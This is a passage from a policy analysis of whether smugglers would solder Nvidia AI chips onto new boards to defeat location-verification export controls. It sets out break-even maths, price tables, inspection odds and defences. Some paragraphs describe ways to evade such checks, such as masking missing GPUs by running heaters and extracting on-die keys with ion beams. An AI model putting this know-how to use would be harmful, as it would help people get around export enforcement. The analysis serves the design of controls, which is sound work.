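Most of the reported repairs to AI chips can be done with the package still on its board, so a repair firm's move into AI chips does not mean that it transplants them.

Practising on AI accelerators is also far more expensive than practising on gaming cards. In 2025 an H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 on Chinese black-market sites, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. A workshop that ruined 20 chips while learning would lose about $40,000 on converted RTX 4090s and about $1 million on H100s. Dead accelerators are cheaper to practise on, but a technician who reworks one can't tell whether a working chip would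 have survived.

The lack of reported accelerator transplants is weak evidence against the inference from gaming cards. No location check is in force, so nobody has needed to defeat one, and a smuggler who had transplanted a chip would keep quiet. Reports would therefore be scarce even if transplants were easy.

### When a transplant would pay

Suppose a chip is worth *V* if nobody touches it, and a successful transplant raises its value by *B*. Labour and parts cost *L*, and the work ruins the chip with probability *p*. The expected gain is then

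(1 − *p*)*B* − *pV* − *L*,

which is positive only if

*p* < (*B* − *L*) / (*B* + *V*).

Suppose a chip is worth $30,000 and a job costs $1,000. If success adds another $30,000, the work pays as long as it ruins fewer than 29,000 / 60,000, or about 48%, of the chips. If success adds only $5,000, the limit drops to 4,000 / 35,000, or about 11%.

Prices for servers with eight B300s allow a more realistic estimate. The B300 has its key on the die, so the figures apply to a hypothetical accelerator that sells for the same price but has its identity on the board. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story from April 2026, gives prices for that month and for late 2025. Mujtaba quotes the June prices from the Financial Times. For November, Ferreira gives the highest asking price in China and a markup of five to six times, and the table uses five. *V*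 is an eighth of the US server price, and *B* is an eighth of the Chinese price minus *V*. Ensei advertises package rework on H100s for up to $8,000, so setting *L* at $10,000 leaves a little for a new board.

| Date | *V* (US price per GPU) | Price per GPU in China | *B* | Highest failure rate that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $62,500 | $71,400 | $8,900 | None; a loss even without failures |
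| April 2026 | $68,750 | $125,000 | $56,250 | 37% |
| June 2026 | $50,000 | $137,500 | $87,500 | 56% |
| November 2026 | $85,000 | $425,000 | $340,000 | 78% |

These limits are rough because the calculation assigns the whole server's value to its GPUs and relies on asking prices, which may differ from sale prices. The sources also differ on the US price. Reuters put it at $550,000 in April, and the Financial Times put it at $400,000 in June. With the higher figure, the June limit would be 43%. The cost of the work matters mainly when the markup is small. At $2,800, the most that the first repair firm in BNN Bloomberg's report charges, a transplant in late 2025 could have been profitable with a failure rate of up to 9%.

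The soldering was no easier in November 2026 than a year earlier, but the failure rate workshops could tolerate had risen from zero to more than three in four. So a repair trade's skill is a poor guide to whether it will attempt a job. Reuters' sources attributed the April price rise to both demand and the crackdown on smuggling, so stricter enforcement can make riskier methods worthwhile by raising prices.

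A ruined chip may also have some scrap value. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of 36. If salvagers recovered four of the stacks and sold each for the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted, the smuggler would get back $16,000, and the April limit would rise from 37% to 42%.

Designing a board, by contrast, costs a small operation more per chip, because it has fewer chips to spread the cost over. If the design cost $1 million, it would add $100 per chip to a batch of 10,000 but $50,000 per chip to a batch of 20. A state could pay that to move 20 chips, but a business would probably look for another way.

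### Cheaper ways into China

All the limits in the table assume that a chip can't sell at the Chinese price without a transplant. At present it can, because no location check prevents it. *B* is therefore zero, and a smuggler who transplanted a chip would lose the cost of the work.

Smugglers move complete systems instead. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports whole racks in a Chinese data centre, and Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports B300s at a state-owned company. Nvidia calls the smuggling "a drop in the bucket". The think tank CNAS estimated that about 100,000 controlled GPUs reached China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million, according to *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025). That range is so wide that the estimate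 shows little more than that the ordinary routes can carry a lot of chips.

Some of those routes have since become harder to use. Chinese companies could avoid smuggling by renting chips in other countries, but a US rule restricting such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers then offered thousands of B300s, many meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A few days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department barred Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other entities from buying advanced chips without a licence, citing the risk of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. These measures raise the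 price of smuggled chips, but they don't make a chip moved to another board worth more than one left on its original board.

A location check might not give smugglers a reason to separate a chip from its identity. If the check only reports where chips are, a smuggler can disconnect the chip and let the registry list it as missing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that verification can't physically stop a violation or force anyone to take part, so it depends on a threat, such as cutting off further sales. A shell company that exists for a single order has no further sales to lose, so it would gain almost nothing by leaving behind the part that holds the chip's identity.

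An established data-centre operator has more to lose. It fits what IAPS calls a covertly adversarial actor, one willing to spend a lot on cheating but anxious not to get caught. For this operator, *B* is the value of staying on good terms with the regulator, which could exceed the value of the chips.

A regulator could also require a lock that disables any chip whose location it can't verify. Disconnecting the chip would then be useless, and *B* could rise to the full difference between the US and Chinese prices. But the lock would also bind the GPU to its identity holder, because the GPU would stop working without the holder's approval. Soldering doesn't defeat that binding, so the workshops' proven skills wouldn't be enough for a transplant in the case where it is most valuable.

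Soldering alone would therefore pay only for a fairly narrow group: buyers with a reputation to protect, whose chips report their location but don't lock, and whose chips have an unbound identity on the board. Even they would compare a transplant with other ways around the check. To get one working chip, a smuggler needs 1 / (1 − *p*) attempts on average, so the extra cost per working chip is

(*pV* + *L*) / (1 − *p*).

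At April's US price, that is $18,750 if one chip in ten fails and $36,250 if one in four does. Chips that left the factory before the check existed would be cheaper while supplies lasted. Near a border, a faster network connection might also be cheaper. IAPS estimates that a private fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk, about 100 kilometres apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Shared among 1,000 GPUs, even the higher price comes to about $7,000 per GPU over five years. But such a line can't hide a move from Johor to Shenzhen, because no signal covers that distance in a millisecond or two.

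A transplanted chip still has to cross the border, so the cost of the transplant is added to the cost of smuggling. The transplant might make smuggling easier, though, because a loose chip package, unlike a server, fits in a coat pocket.

Rework would become the preferred route only if most chips on the market carried a check, the manufacturer left the identity on the board, and buyers could no longer use false paperwork to get chips for less than about $20,000 extra each.

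### Hiding thousands of transplants

Capacity would not be the main difficulty in transplanting GPUs in large numbers. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, claims to have 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Mulligan. Transplanting that many would take the busier of the two Shenzhen repair firms 20 months at its maximum of 500 a month. A factory as fast as the one that dismantled 4,000 gaming cards in a month would need about ten weeks.

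The trade appears to be open in China. Gamers Nexus found that what Americans call a black market is just a market there, and TechSpot reports that one of the repair firms advertises its facilities on social media.

The smuggler would also have to hide that the chips were missing from the registered site. At eight GPUs per server, 10,000 transplants would leave 1,250 servers full of stripped boards there. An H100 module can draw 700 watts, so the site's electricity use might fall by as much as 7 megawatts. An auditor could notice the drop on the electricity bill, but the smuggler could run heaters to use the same power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $50 a month per missing GPU, which is trivial compared with the tens of thousands of dollars at stake on each chip.

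Random inspections would be much harder to defeat. If a fraction *f* of the boards has no GPU and an inspector opens *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

When one board in ten is empty, opening 30 gives a 96% chance of catching the operator, whether the site has 2,000 boards or 200,000. When only one in a hundred is empty, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to open about 300 to reach 95%. Small schemes are therefore much harder to catch than large ones, although they also struggle to pay for a board design. The inspector could also run a test job without removing any coolers. This would expose a stripped board, which can't do a GPU's calculations, provided that the server has no connection to a GPU elsewhere.

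Those inspections need staff, and Mulligan describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, as sorely underfunded.

The site's staff are a greater danger to the smuggler, because technicians who replace failed modules would see the bare pads. If 20 people knew the secret and each had a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of it lasting three years would be only about 30% (0.98⁶⁰). The 20 people and the 2% are guesses, but the risk of exposure grows with every additional person and year.

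Discarded parts could also expose the scheme. If 20% of the packages failed, 10,000 attempts would leave 2,000 dead packages, which scrap dealers or memory salvagers might buy. If a package carried a readable unit number, an investigator who found it in Shenzhen could check whether the same GPU was still reporting from Malaysia.

IAPS concludes that location checks combined with a registry would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most groups other than states. The risks from staff and inspections support that view, if inspectors actually visit.

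### Attacks on the key, and the replies

Researchers who study physical tampering worry less about soldering than about someone reading the key out of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls key extraction the main security issue. According to Tee and Happel, an attacker might do it with a laser scanning microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits. Mulligan writes that needing such tools might not deter a motivated attacker.

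Harrison and colleagues would still regard a key on the die as progress. They found that careful design and implementation could prevent most of the board attacks they reviewed, for example by having chips authenticate each other. An attacker then has to attack the chip itself, which costs far more. Their example is the Xbox One, whose designers treated every exposed pin on the board as a target but didn't worry about attacks on the chip, because those would cost more than several video games. An accelerator is worth as much as a thousand video games, so this example isn't very reassuring. Harrison and colleagues accept that states might attack the chips in highly critical systems, but argue that it is still worthwhile to force them to do so.

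Each H100 has its own key, so a laboratory would have to repeat the extraction for every GPU. The break-even formula also applies here, but *L* is much larger and *p* is unknown.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the die, all of which must authorize the chip before it will work. To bypass them, an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to each chip, on circuits with features finer than most ion-beam tools can resolve. This design protects against bypassing the off-switch much better than it protects against stealing a secret key, because an attacker has to read the key in only one place.

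Another defense is to make tampering destroy the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a retrofit that puts the accelerator and its secure processor in one tamper-proof enclosure, so that trying to separate them or extract the key could trigger self-destruction. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a similar device, a sensor that a manufacturer could package with a valuable chip. Such devices raise *p*. If 90% of attempts destroyed the chip, a transplant at April's US price would break even only if the GPU sold in China for ($68,750 + $10,000) / 0.1 = $787,500, almost twice the November asking price.

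False alarms would cost honest owners money. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose 100 of them, worth about $7 million. It is unclear how close real sensors would come to stopping 90% of attempts. Harrison and colleagues found that researchers usually test tamper detection on cases they choose themselves, and that hardly anyone has measured how subtle a skilled attack could be.
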